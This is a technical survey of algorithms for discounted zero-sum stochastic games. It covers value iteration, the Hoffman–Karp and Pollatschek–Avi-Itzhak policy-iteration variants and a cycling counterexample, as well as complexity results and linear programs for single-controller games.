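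For any fixed number of states, the running time is polynomial in the number of actions and the length of the input numbers. No earlier algorithm had this property. However, the exponent of the polynomial is O(S)^(S²). With a hidden constant of 1, the exponent for three states would be 3⁹ = 19,683. Computing a rough approximation takes almost as long, because the algorithm must still solve the smaller games in its recursion to nearly full precision.

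### One large matrix game

Attia and Oliu-Barton gave a more direct method in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*. If both players fix an action in every state, play follows a Markov chain, and the discounted payoffs from the S states solve a system of S linear equations. By Cramer's rule, the payoff from starting state k is a ratio of two determinants, dₖ/d₀, where d₀ is always positive.

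Putting these payoffs in a table, with a row for each of the maximiser's A^S fixed plans and a column for each of the minimiser's B^S, and solving it as a matrix game gives the wrong answer. This is because a player who draws a plan at random at the start then repeats the same action at every visit to a state, instead of drawing again each time. In the two-state example, the payoff is 6 if both players always use their first action, 2 if both always use their second, and 0 otherwise. That table has value 1.5, while the value of the stochastic game is about 1.07.

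The formula instead uses a table with entries dₖ − z d₀, where z is a guess for the value. Each determinant is linear in a player's mixture at any single state. So if a player mixes independently in each state, averaging the determinants over the resulting plans gives exactly the determinants for that stationary strategy. If z is the true value, each player can secure 0 in this table by using an optimal stationary strategy, so the table's value is 0. Raising z lowers every entry, so no other z gives the table value 0.

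For the two-state example, after division by a common factor, the table is

| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| **First action** | 3 − 0.5z | −z |
| **Second action** | −z | 1 − 0.5z |

Its value is 0 when (3 − 0.5z)(1 − 0.5z) = z², which simplifies to 3z² + 8z − 12 = 0, the same equation as before.

A program can again find z by bisection, solving one linear program for each binary digit. Each starting state has its own table, so the program can compute the value of one state without computing the others. Oliu-Barton turns this into an exact algorithm that runs in time polynomial in S, A^S, B^S and the length of the input numbers. The algorithm also works for long-run averages, and it reduces the running time's dependence on the number of states from doubly to singly exponential.

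| Method | Growth with the number of states | Growth as γ approaches 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | polynomial | roughly 1/(1−γ) | approximation |
| Recursive bisection | exponent of order O(S)^(S²) | polynomial in the digits of γ | exact |
| One large matrix game | polynomial in A^S and B^S | polynomial in the digits of γ | exact |

The last two methods are attractive only when the game has very few states and γ is extremely close to 1. With ten states and three actions per player, Oliu-Barton's table has 59,049 rows and as many columns. That makes about 3.5 billion entries, each of which requires computing two determinants. For the chase with 10,000 states and four moves per player, the table would have about 10⁶⁰²⁰ rows.

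### How hard the problem is

Value iteration is efficient for a fixed γ, but not if γ is part of the input. Adding another 9 to a value such as γ = 0.999 makes the input one digit longer and multiplies the number of sweeps by about ten, so the running time can be exponential in the length of the input.

Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for this general problem, even when the players take turns. Hansen and colleagues point out that solving turn-based discounted games is polynomial-time equivalent to solving Condon's simple stochastic games, whose complexity is a famous open problem. A sufficiently accurate polynomial-time method for games with simultaneous moves would also solve turn-based games.

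Some evidence nevertheless suggests that turn-based games are easier. *Algorithms for Linear Equations with Min and Max Operators* (Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that deciding whether the value of such a game exceeds a given number belongs to UP ∩ coUP. This means that every "yes" or "no" answer has exactly one certificate of a prescribed form, which a computer can check quickly. A problem in this class is very unlikely to be NP-hard. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) solves turn-based games with average payoffs exactly in polynomial time when only a fixed number of positions involve chance.

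For simultaneous moves, the known bounds are much weaker. According to Asadi and colleagues, the value of a reachability game can be compared with a rational number in polynomial space, by expressing the question as a sentence about real numbers. This bound also applies to discounted games, because they can be rewritten as reachability games. The payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and play ends after each round with probability 1−γ. Play then moves to the target with probability equal to that round's scaled payoff, and otherwise to a losing state. The probability of reaching the target is therefore 1−γ times the scaled game's discounted payoff.

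Asadi and colleagues also note that the comparison for reachability games is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, which asks whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers exceeds a given whole number. No one has shown that this problem is in NP. Square roots appear in discounted games too, such as the √13 in the two-state example, and if a state leads at random to several such games, its value includes a sum of their roots.

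Finding an approximate equilibrium avoids these exact comparisons. Deng and colleagues showed that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium in general-sum games is in PPAD, which includes zero-sum games as a special case. Their hardness result does not extend to zero-sum games, where value iteration finds such an equilibrium in polynomial time for any fixed γ.

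## Policy iteration: fewer rounds of matrix games

Value iteration passes only the values from one sweep to the next. Policy iteration also uses the players' mixed strategies. It computes the payoffs the players would receive if they used those strategies forever, and takes these payoffs as the new estimates before solving the matrix games again. The method began in the literature on Markov decision processes, where a stationary strategy is usually called a "policy".

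Evaluating fixed strategies requires no linear programs. If the players use stationary strategies x and y, let r_xy(s) be the expected payoff of one round in state s, and P_xy the matrix of probabilities of moving between states. The long-run payoffs u then solve

u = r_xy + γ P_xy u,

which is a system of S linear equations with S unknowns. A program can solve it directly in about S³/3 multiplications, or approximately by repeated substitution. Each substitution takes one multiplication for every nonzero entry of P_xy, far less than a sweep in games where the linear programs take most of the time.

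A sweep adds one more round of play to the estimates, while an evaluation adds all later rounds at once. In the repeated game between Chooser and Hider, the first sweep already finds the optimal mixtures, so evaluating them gives the exact value immediately.

### Hoffman–Karp: fixing one player's strategy

Hoffman and Karp brought this idea to games in 1966. Their *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* dealt with play that never ends, whereas Shapley had assumed that it stops with probability 1. Raghavan gives the discounted version, which repeats three steps:

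1. Build the tables from the current estimates, solve them, and keep the minimiser's strategy y.
2. Hold y fixed and solve the Markov decision process that the maximiser then faces.
3. Use the values of this one-player problem as the new estimates.

The method always converges. To see why, let T_y v be the result of a one-player sweep against y, which records the highest expected payoff of any row in each state. The minimiser cannot push this payoff below the value of the table, so T_y v ≥ Tv in every state, with equality if y is optimal in the tables built from v.

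Suppose v comes from an earlier round, in which the minimiser's strategy was y. Then v solves the one-player problem for y, so v = T_y v ≥ Tv. Let y′ be the minimiser's new strategy, which is optimal in the tables built from v. A one-player sweep against y′ turns v into Tv, so it raises no estimate. One-player sweeps preserve order, so further sweeps against y′ raise no estimate either. The estimates converge to the new list v′, so v′ ≤ Tv ≤ v.

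The new list is also never below the true values, because it is the most the maximiser can win against one particular strategy. It therefore lies between the true values and Tv, so from the second round on, each round is at least as accurate as a sweep from the same estimates. The usual stopping rule also works, because the error of v′ is at most γ/(1−γ) times the change from v to v′.

In the two-state example with γ = 0.5, the minimiser plays column 1 a quarter of the time in the first round of matrix games from v = 0. Against this strategy, the maximiser gets a discounted total of 6/7 by always playing row 1 and 1.2 by always playing row 2, so the first estimate is 1.2. The next three estimates are 1.0909, 1.0737 and 1.0709, which approach the true value of about 1.0704 from above. Each round reduces the error to about 16 percent of its previous size, compared with 29 percent for value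 iteration.

The disadvantage is that the second step requires solving a one-player problem. The implementation in *Efficient exploration of zero-sum stochastic games* does this by policy iteration, an inner loop that may solve several systems of S equations before the next round of matrix games.

Methods between value iteration and Hoffman–Karp fix the minimiser's strategy and perform a set number of one-player sweeps instead of solving the maximiser's problem completely. One sweep gives value iteration, and infinitely many give Hoffman–Karp. Van der Wal (1981), in *Stochastic Dynamic Programming*, studies these "value-oriented" methods and treats Hoffman–Karp as a special case. The argument above covers all of them if the first sweep raises no estimate, for instance when every state starts at R/(1−γ).

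### Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak: fixing both strategies

In 1969 Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a method that avoids the one-player problem. It keeps both players' strategies from the matrix games and solves the single linear system for u. Some authors call it naive policy iteration.

In the two-state example, both players use their first action a quarter of the time when v = 0. The expected payoff of a round in state 1 is then 3 × 1/16 + 1 × 9/16 = 3/4, and play stays in state 1 with probability 1/16 + 9/16 = 5/8. The long-run payoff u satisfies

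u = 3/4 + 0.5 × 5/8 × u,

which gives u = 12/11, or about 1.091. The tables built from this estimate raise the probability of the first action to 17/56, and evaluating the new strategies gives 2388/2231, or about 1.07037. Value iteration has reached 0.977 after the same two rounds of matrix games.

| Rounds of matrix games | Error of value iteration | Error of Hoffman–Karp | Error of Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak |
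|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.093 | 0.021 | 0.0000045 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.0033 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |

Value iteration needs about 10 sweeps to match the second estimate of Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak and about 24 to match the third.

Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proved that their method converges if the players have little influence on which state comes next. Raghavan states the condition in terms of the difference between the highest and lowest probability that the players' actions can give each next state. For every current state, these differences must add up to at most (1−γ)/γ.

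If the actions have no influence on the next state, the sum is 0 and the condition holds for every γ. All entries of a table then contain the same continuation value, so the strategies never change and the first evaluation is exact. At γ = 0.9 the sum must not exceed 0.11, which few interesting games satisfy. The two-state example fails the condition even at γ = 0.5, where the limit is 1. From state 1, the actions can move the probability of each next state from 0 to 1, so the sum is 2. The method still converges on this example, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

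### Why it is Newton's method

Newton's method looks for a zero of a function by replacing the function with its tangent and moving to the tangent's zero. Here the function is Tv − v, which is zero exactly at the true values.

The tangent depends on how the value of a matrix game responds to its entries. If both players have a unique optimal strategy, a small increase in the entry for actions a and b raises the value by x(a)y(b) times that increase, because this is how often the players land on that entry. Raising the estimate for s′ raises every entry in state s by γp(s′|s,a,b) times as much. The derivative of T at v is therefore the matrix γP_xy, where x and y are the optimal strategies in the tables built from v. Newton's method takes the step

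v′ = v + (I − γP_xy)⁻¹(Tv − v),

where I is the identity matrix. Since Tv = r_xy + γP_xy v, the right-hand side simplifies to (I − γP_xy)⁻¹ r_xy. This is the solution u of the evaluation equations, so the two methods take the same step.

This explains the speed in the example. When Newton's method is close to a solution and the function is smooth around it, each step roughly squares the error, which doubles the number of correct digits. This fast convergence isn't guaranteed far from a solution.

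In a Markov decision process where only the maximiser has a choice, Tv in each state is the largest of several linear functions of v. Its graph bends only upwards, so every tangent lies on or below it, and after the first step the estimates can only rise towards the true values. Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning In Zero-Sum Markov Games*, describe this in terms of strategies, where each new strategy is at least as good as the last because the maximiser could have kept the old one.

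With two players, the maximiser bends the graph upwards and the minimiser bends it downwards, so a tangent can cross it. The new pair of strategies may then have a higher or lower value than the old pair, and neither change shows that the estimates have improved.

### How the method can cycle

Winnicki and Srikant credit van der Wal with showing in 1978 that the method of Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak does not converge in general. A game with one undecided state is enough to make it cycle. Let γ = 0.75, and let the maximiser receive 3 or 6 in row 1 and 2 or 1 in row 2, depending on the column. Play stays in the same state, except that after row 1 and column 2 it continues there only with probability 1/3 and otherwise moves to a state with no further payoffs. For an estimate v, the table is

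| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3 + 0.75v | 6 + 0.25v |
| **Row 2** | 2 + 0.75v | 1 + 0.75v |

The value of the game is 8. At v = 8, the matrix entries are 9 and 8 in the first row and 8 and 7 in the second, so row 1 and column 2 give a saddle point with value 8.

With a starting estimate of v = 0, the first table has a saddle point at row 1 and column 1. If the players keep to these actions, the maximiser receives 3 in every round, for a total of 12. At v = 12, the entries are 12 and 9 in the first row and 11 and 10 in the second, so the saddle point moves to row 2 and column 2. With these actions, the maximiser receives 1 in every round, for a total of 4. At v = 4, the saddle point returns to row 1 and column 1, and the next estimate is 12 again, so the method alternates between 12 and 4 forever.

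Errors in the estimate change the strategies too much. When the estimate is too low, the minimiser concedes 3 each round, although it would lose less by ending the game early. When the estimate is too high, the minimiser chooses the column that might end the game, and the maximiser gives up a payoff of 6 to keep play going. The slope of Tv is 0.75 below v = 6, 0.25 between 6 and 10, and 0.75 again above 10. Both tangents the method uses come from the steeper outer parts, but the solution lies in the flatter middle part.

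Value iteration converges to 8 in this game. Starting from 0, its first five estimates are 3, 5.25, 6.94, 7.73 and 7.93. Hoffman–Karp also starts with 12. In the second round it fixes only the minimiser's choice, column 2, and computes the maximiser's best reply, row 1, which gives the exact value of 8.

### Filar and Tolwinski's line search

Numerical analysts often stop Newton's method from overshooting by shortening its steps. Filar and Tolwinski applied this to games in 1991. Their method computes the same step as before, then tries the full step, half of it, a quarter and so on (or another sequence of shrinking fractions), and uses the first that sufficiently lowers the sum of the squared changes that one more sweep would make.

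This works on the cycling game. At v = 12, a sweep would change the estimate by 2. After the full step to v = 4, a sweep would still change it by 2, so the method rejects that step. Half the step leads to v = 8, the exact value.

Filar and Tolwinski argued that their method always converges because each step lowers the sum of squares, and the sum is zero only at the true values. But their argument assumes that a suitable fraction always exists. According to Badger and colleagues, Pérolat and colleagues noticed this gap in 2016 but still supposed that the method worked.

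The three-state game with a tie that Badger and colleagues published in 2025 refutes the convergence theorem. With γ = 0.6 and all estimates at 0, suppose the solver returns the worse of the minimiser's two tied actions. The evaluation then gives about 0.04 for the first state and −1.25 and 1.25 for the other two. The sum of squares is 1 at the start. After a fraction α of the step, it is about

1 + 0.12α + 1.13α²,

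which exceeds 1 for every positive α, so no fraction passes the test.

Even the smallest step breaks the tie in favour of the minimiser's other action, and the sum of squares rises. The formula for the slope of the sum instead gives a fall of 2α for small α, because it treats the minimiser's action as fixed. The function has a kink at the tie, so a single tangent does not describe it on both sides.

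Only the minimiser has a choice in this game, so it is a Markov decision process. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's original method solves it in two rounds, so the line search fixes one kind of failure but introduces another. Filar and Tolwinski's theorem assumes that the method starts from the largest payoff instead of from 0, but Badger and colleagues give a similar game in which it also fails from there. They add that avoiding exact ties at the start may not be enough, since the search could take ever smaller steps towards a kink without passing it.

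### Looking further ahead

Winnicki and Srikant restore convergence by improving the estimates before computing the strategies. Each iteration of their method has three parts:

1. Perform H−1 ordinary sweeps.
2. Solve the matrix games once more and keep both strategies.
3. Starting from the estimates after the sweeps, perform m substitutions in the evaluation equations for these strategies.

With H = 1 and very large m, this is the method of Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak. The extra sweeps are known as lookahead, and Winnicki and Srikant point to game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which search several moves ahead. They prove convergence from any start if

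γ^(H−1) + 2(1+γᵐ) γ^(H−1)/(1−γ) < 1.

The proof compares how much the sweeps reduce the error with how much the evaluation can increase it. If the error at the start of the iteration is e, the sweeps reduce it to at most γ^(H−1)e. The residual is then at most (1+γ)γ^(H−1)e, and the payoffs of the strategies differ from the estimates by at most 1/(1−γ) times this residual. If H is large enough, this difference is smaller than e.

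The condition restricts the algorithm's settings, not the game, so a user can always satisfy it. But it requires a lot of lookahead when γ is close to 1. With full evaluation, the smallest permitted H is 4 at γ = 0.5, 30 at γ = 0.9 and 529 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9 and H = 30, the theorem guarantees only that each iteration reduces the error to 94 percent of its previous size, while thirty sweeps of ordinary value iteration are guaranteed to reduce it to about 4 percent. The theorem therefore shows that the method converges with enough lookahead, but not that it is faster than value iteration. It can be faster only in games where the error shrinks more quickly than the worst-case bound.

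Bertsekas proposes a different modification in *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration for Sequential Zero-Sum Games and Minimax Control* (2021). Winnicki and Srikant say that it converges but needs more storage.

*Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2026) adds a regularising term to the matrix games. The term typically favours more even mixtures, and it makes the strategies change gradually as the estimates change, instead of jumping from one corner of the table to another as they do in the cycling game. The method evaluates both strategies together, without solving a Markov decision process, and weakens the term over time. The paper proves that the method converges from any start at a geometric rate. It also treats the players alike, whereas Hoffman–Karp gives different estimates depending on whose strategy it fixes.

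### Falling back on a sweep

Badger and colleagues keep the fast step of Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak but check the result before using it. In their residual conditioned policy iteration, a round goes as follows, leaving aside small allowances for solver error:

1. Solve the matrix games built from the current estimates v. This gives Tv, the residual of v and both strategies.
2. Solve the linear system for the strategies' long-run payoffs u.
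3. Solve the matrix games built from u to find its residual.
4. If the residual of u is at most γ times that of v, use u as the new estimates.
5. Otherwise, either improve u by ordinary sweeps until it passes the test, or discard it and use Tv.

A parameter caps the number of repair sweeps the method may plan for in the last step. If it is 0, the method never repairs u and uses Tv instead whenever u fails.

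Each round multiplies the residual by at most γ, whichever option the method takes, because an ordinary sweep always does so. A cycle would have to return to an earlier residual, so the method cannot cycle. In the cycling game, it accepts the step from 0 to 12 because the residual falls from 3 to 2, which is below 0.75 × 3. It rejects the step from 12 to 4, which would leave the residual at 2, and takes the sweep to 10 instead. At 10 the two rows tie in column 2. If the solver picks row 1, the next evaluation gives the exact value of 8. If it picks row 2, the method falls back on one more sweep and finds 8 in the round after that.

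The check usually wastes little work. When u passes the test, the next round would need to solve the matrix games in step 3 anyway. When u fails, the method discards it, and the round has solved two sets of matrix games but made only as much progress as one sweep.

### Measured running times

Raghavan reports that in Breton's tests on random games, the method of Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak was the fastest whenever it converged. According to Winnicki and Srikant, van der Wal found the same in 1978 when he compared the method with value iteration.

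Badger and colleagues ran a larger comparison on their random games with dense transitions, where each player has 1 to 10 actions in each state. The table shows median times in seconds. Partial policy iteration is a variant of Hoffman–Karp that solves the one-player problem only approximately.

| Method | 20 to 100 states | 200 to 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 3.4 | 253.0 |
| Winnicki–Srikant | 1.0 | – |
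| Partial policy iteration | 0.6 | – |
| Hoffman–Karp | 0.5 | – |
| Filar–Tolwinski | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Residual conditioned policy iteration | 0.3 | 2.3 |

The dashes mark methods that exceeded the time limit on the larger games. Value iteration had a longer limit so that it could serve as a reference.

On the larger games, the three methods that evaluate both strategies at once are over 100 times as fast as value iteration. The check in residual conditioned policy iteration adds no measurable time, and the medians are the same with no repair sweeps as with unlimited ones. Filar and Tolwinski's method does well despite the counterexample, perhaps because exact ties are rare in random games.

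Badger and colleagues also tested robust Markov decision processes, in which an adversary chooses the transition probabilities within set limits. These problems resemble games, and the same algorithms apply. On inventory problems with 40 to 200 states, value iteration had a median time of 6.6 hours, while residual conditioned policy iteration took about 85 seconds. Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak had a similar median of 87 seconds, but plots of its progress on these problems show that it stops converging after about 100 seconds and cycles, so some runs may never finish.

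In a gambling problem the advantage shrank to a factor of two. The gambler receives a reward only on reaching a target sum, and each round of optimisation propagates that reward back by just one step. The strategies in most states are not worth evaluating exactly until the reward has propagated to those states. On the smaller gambling problems, Hoffman–Karp took 14.4 seconds and value iteration took 8.7 seconds.

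These tests cover at most 1,000 states. Solving the linear system directly at that size takes about 300 million multiplications, which a modern processor can finish in well under a second. With 100,000 states, the number rises to about 3 × 10¹⁴, and storing a dense matrix alone takes 80 gigabytes. Larger games therefore need sparse solvers or repeated substitution, and the measured speedups may not hold at that scale.

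Each round of policy iteration also solves as many matrix games as a sweep of value iteration. In the pursuit game with four pursuers, one round takes a little over three days at one millisecond per state. If five rounds replaced the 90 sweeps, and evaluation took no time, the total would fall from 294 days to 16. A fifth pursuer would raise that total to more than two years.

### What the worst-case guarantees cover

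In games with simultaneous moves, a round of Hoffman–Karp is at least as accurate as a sweep of value iteration from the same estimates, and a round of residual conditioned policy iteration reduces the residual by at least the factor guaranteed for a sweep. For a fixed γ, both methods therefore find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time. These guarantees don't show that either method needs fewer rounds than value iteration, and the evidence for the hundredfold speedups comes only from experiments.

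A round can also take more computation than a sweep. Badger and colleagues say their method's worst-case complexity is no worse than value iteration's, but their bound for each round has an extra S³ term for solving the linear system. With five actions per player and dense transitions, this term exceeds the rest of the bound once the game has more than about 110 states. Solving the system approximately would avoid the S³ term. The guarantee would still hold, because the test on u doesn't depend on how u was computed.

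In turn-based games, Hoffman–Karp stops with the exact values after finitely many rounds. The minimiser always has an optimal strategy that does not randomise, and there are only finitely many non-randomised strategies. Each round lowers the estimates until the algorithm reaches the solution, so it never uses the same strategy twice. This argument by itself does not rule out exponentially many rounds.

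Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, proved a much lower limit. If M is the total number of actions in all states, the number of rounds is at most of the order of

M/(1−γ) × log( S/(1−γ) ).

For a fixed γ this makes the method strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the numbers of states and actions, not on how many digits the payoffs and probabilities have. As with value iteration, the bound is no longer polynomial if γ is part of the input. The result extends work by Ye, who proved a similar but weaker bound for Markov decision processes.

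This theorem doesn't apply to games with simultaneous moves, although Badger and colleagues cite it when they say that Hoffman–Karp takes polynomial time in the worst case. In these games the minimiser can choose from infinitely many mixtures, and Hoffman–Karp may approach the solution without ever reaching it. Starting from v = 0, for instance, it never reaches the irrational value of the two-state example.

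## Games in which the matrix games become simpler or disappear

Policy iteration often needs far fewer rounds than value iteration, but each round still requires solving a matrix game at every state. In some games, a few comparisons can replace these matrix games, or one linear program can replace the whole iteration. Whether either is possible depends on which players influence the payoffs and which influence the next state.

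### Turn-based games

In a turn-based game, if the maximiser chooses in a state, the value of that state's table is its largest entry, as in a Markov decision process. If the minimiser chooses, the value is the smallest entry. A few comparisons therefore replace each linear program, but the number of sweeps stays the same.

Treating simultaneous moves as if the players took turns changes the game, because the second player to move sees the first player's choice. The turn-based game still gives a lower bound on the original value if the maximiser always moves first, and an upper bound if the minimiser does. For the repeated game between Chooser and Hider with γ = 0.9, the bounds are 0 and 10, and the true value is 20/3. If the bounds agree at every state, the original game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and it can be found without a linear program.

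### Keeping values for one player's states

In an alternating game, every move by one player leads to a state where the other chooses. Let v₁ and v₂ be the lists of values for the maximiser's and the minimiser's states. Then

v₁(s) = max over a of ( r₁(s,a) + γ Σ p₁(s′|s,a) v₂(s′) ),
v₂(s) = min over b of ( r₂(s,b) + γ Σ p₂(s′|s,b) v₁(s′) ).

*Faithful Decoding* (Peng, Stachurski and colleagues, 2026) substitutes the second equation into the first, which leaves an equivalent system for v₁ alone. Each iteration applies the minimum and then the maximum, so it multiplies the error by at most γ². Once v₁ has converged, one use of the second equation gives v₂.

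Ordinary sweeps over all states do twice the necessary work because they compute two independent sequences. The new v₁ depends only on the old v₂, and the new v₂ only on the old v₁. With γ = 0.99, payoffs of at most 1 and an accuracy of 0.01, the reduced system needs 459 iterations instead of 917 sweeps, and each iteration takes no more work than a sweep.

The saving is larger if the maximiser's moves lead to only a few of the minimiser's states. The other minimiser states can only be starting positions, so the iteration can skip them until the end. Suppose there are 1,000 maximiser states and 100,000 minimiser states, and the maximiser's moves lead to only 2,000 of the minimiser states. If each state takes one unit of work, 459 reduced iterations and the final step take about 1.5 million units, compared with 46 million for applying both equations to all states 459 times. For games, Peng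 and colleagues support the method with operation counts like these. Their measured speedups, of up to 70,000 times, come from a one-player investment problem.

### Worst cases and typical cases without chance moves

In a deterministic discounted game, the players take turns and every action leads to a fixed next state. Nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm that worked for every discount factor until November 2026, when Lu and colleagues found one as a step towards their result on average payoffs. Their algorithm keeps a strategy for each player and computes what each strategy guarantees. It then solves an auxiliary problem around the midpoint of the two guarantees and uses the solution to change some actions. This at least halves the largest gap between the guarantees.

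Halving alone would never close the gap completely. But every possible gap is a combination, with small whole-number coefficients, of a limited list of discounted payoffs. Lu and colleagues show that such combinations fall into polynomially many ranges of size. Repeated halving passes through each range in polynomially many rounds, so the gap reaches exactly 0 after polynomially many rounds in total. The algorithm is not a practical replacement for older methods, since the proof's upper bound for one subroutine is on the order of S⁶⁰ probes.

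For turn-based games with many chance moves, Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, give a bound of

( log( 1/((1−γ)ε) ) )^(C log² S)

operations and sweeps, where C is a constant and ε is the accuracy after rescaling the values to lie between 0 and 1. The algorithm keeps a box that contains the true values and repeatedly works out, for each state, which side of the box it can safely move inwards. It uses only the contraction property, so it can also approximate the values of games with simultaneous moves, although each sweep then still solves all the matrix games. The bound grows much more slowly than 1/(1−γ) as γ approaches 1. For ordinary discount factors it is useless: with C = 1, 10,000 states and γ = 0.99, it exceeds 10⁸⁰, while value iteration needs 917 sweeps.

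Simpler methods can take exponentially many steps in the worst case. Dantzig's rule changes the maximiser's action at one state at a time, always where the immediate advantage is largest, and then recomputes the minimiser's best reply. In deterministic one-player problems, the rule takes polynomial time for every γ. *A Common Exponential Lower Bound for Dantzig and Modified Simplex* (Qiao and Yao, 2026) constructs two-player games with 6k + 6 states on which the rule makes 2^(k+1) − k − 2 changes. For k = 20, that is 126 states and about 2.1 million changes.

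In a one-player problem, switching to an action that creates a profitable cycle makes a lot of progress because the gain repeats each time round the cycle. With two players, the minimiser can respond by leaving the cycle and so remove most of the gain. Choosing the switch with the largest gain after the minimiser's response does not help, since Qiao and Yao prove a similar lower bound for that rule. *Simple Strategy-Iteration with Dantzig's Rule is not Strongly Polynomial* (2026) independently proves an exponential lower bound for Dantzig's rule, and a weaker but still superpolynomial one for unit weights.

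These examples require γ to be extremely close to 1. For k = 20, Qiao and Yao's construction uses 1−γ ≤ 6 × 10⁻¹¹, so it does not conflict with the polynomial bounds on strategy iteration for fixed γ. The games can also be solved in linear time by working backwards from their final states.

Two studies from October 2026 help explain why such slow runs are rare in practice. Loff and Skomra (2026), in *Smoothed Analysis of Policy Iteration and Value Iteration*, add independent random noise to every payoff of any deterministic game. They prove that suitable versions of both methods then finish, with high probability, in time polynomial in the number of states and the inverse of the noise level. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) proves a polynomial bound on the expected time for a variant of policy iteration.

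In Loff and Skomra's proof, the payoffs for which a given pair of strategies is optimal form a region. Hard games lie very close to a border between regions, where games with noisy payoffs rarely fall. This explanation fits games with measured payoffs better than pursuit games, where nearly every payoff is exactly 0.

### Games in which one player moves the state

In a single-controller game, both players influence the payoffs, but only one of them influences the next state. Suppose this is the minimiser, so that the transition probabilities have the form p(s′|s,b). The attempt to put a general stochastic game into one linear program failed because its constraints multiplied the maximiser's probabilities by the unknown values. Here the continuation value is the same for every row, and the maximiser's probabilities add up to 1, so they drop out of that term. What remains is linear:

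maximise Σ v(s)
subject to Σ x(s,a) r(s,a,b) + γ Σ p(s′|s,b) v(s′) ≥ v(s) for every state s and column b,
Σ x(s,a) = 1 for every s, and x(s,a) ≥ 0.

If x and v satisfy these constraints, then applying the first constraint round after round shows that x guarantees at least v(s) from every state s, so no v(s) can exceed the true value. The true values and an optimal strategy also satisfy the constraints, so they maximise the sum.

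The dual program gives the minimiser's strategy. It has a variable y(s,b) for each state s and column b. This variable measures how often play visits s and the minimiser picks b there, counting one start from each state and discounting later visits. Dividing y(s,b) by the sum of these variables over all columns at s gives the probability that the minimiser picks b in s. The sum is at least 1 because play starts once in every state.

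Raghavan illustrates the program with a game in which the minimiser's column decides the next state.

| State 1 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | 2 |
| **Row 2** | 5 | 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 4 |
| **Next state** | 1 | 2 |

| State 2 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| **Row 2** | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| **Next state** | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Write x₁, x₂, x₃ for the maximiser's probabilities in state 1 and z₁, z₂ for those in state 2. The five columns give the constraints

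x₁ + 5x₂ + γv₁ ≥ v₁
2x₁ + 4x₃ + γv₂ ≥ v₁
6z₂ + γv₁ ≥ v₂
3z₁ + 2z₂ + γv₂ ≥ v₂
6z₁ + γv₁ ≥ v₂.

With γ = 0.5, the first four constraints hold with equality at the optimum and x₁ = 0. The solution is v₁ = 500/107 (about 4.67) and v₂ = 544/107 (about 5.08). The maximiser plays rows 2 and 3 of state 1 with probabilities 50/107 and 57/107, and the two rows of state 2 with probabilities 58/107 and 49/107. The fifth constraint holds with strict inequality, so the minimiser never uses column 3 of state 2.

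The minimiser plays column 1 with probability 4/9 in state 1 and 1/7 in state 2, and column 2 otherwise. At γ = 0.9 the values rise to about 24.6 and 25.1, but the mixtures do not change. The mixtures make the maximiser's useful rows equally good, and the continuation value does not affect that comparison because it is the same for every row of a column. Raghavan notes that the controlling player always has a stationary strategy that remains optimal for all γ close enough to 1.

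The solution comes from a single linear program with rational coefficients, so it is rational, unlike that of the earlier example with √13. Raghavan calls this the orderfield property, meaning that at least one solution lies in the smallest ordered number field that contains the game's data.

### One large program or many small ones

The example's program has seven unknowns. To guarantee values within 0.01 at γ = 0.5, value iteration started from zero needs 11 sweeps and so solves 22 smaller programs. In general, the large program has S(A+1) unknowns, SB inequalities and S equations, not counting the constraints that keep probabilities nonnegative. With 10,000 states and five actions per player, it has 60,000 unknowns. Value iteration at γ = 0.99 would solve about 9.2 million programs with six unknowns each.

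Whether the large program takes less work than value iteration depends on the number of states and on γ. The earlier bound for interior-point methods grows like S^3.5 for the large program, while the work of solving a sweep's matrix games grows in proportion to S. By this count, with five actions per player, the large program takes less work for up to about 13 states at γ = 0.99 and up to about 260 at γ = 0.99999. Most of its coefficients are zero, so a solver that exploits this can do much better than the bound.

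The large program is most attractive when γ is very close to 1 or the answer must be exact. Raghavan gives a counterpart for long-run average payoffs, where value iteration has no simple stopping rule. It is also a single program, with two unknowns per state in addition to the maximiser's probabilities.

### Control that switches from state to state

In a switching-control game, at most one player influences the next state in each state, but it can be a different player in different states. These games also have rational solutions when their data are rational. The linear program no longer works directly, because in states that the maximiser controls, the continuation value depends on the row. But if we fix the maximiser's mixtures in those states, the minimiser alone controls what remains. This suggests a finite method:

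1. Choose a mixture for the maximiser in every state that the maximiser controls.
2. Solve the remaining single-controller game with one linear program.
3. Use the resulting values to build the matrix games at the states the maximiser controls, solve them, and take the new mixtures.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the values stop changing.

The values never fall, and because the new mixtures are optimal in the new tables, each round raises the values at least as much as an ordinary sweep would. The method also stops after finitely many rounds. In a state that the maximiser controls, the continuation value adds the same number to every entry of a row, which changes how attractive each mixture is but not the corner solutions of the state's linear program. The maximiser therefore chooses from a finite list, and no combination repeats because the values rise until the game is solved.

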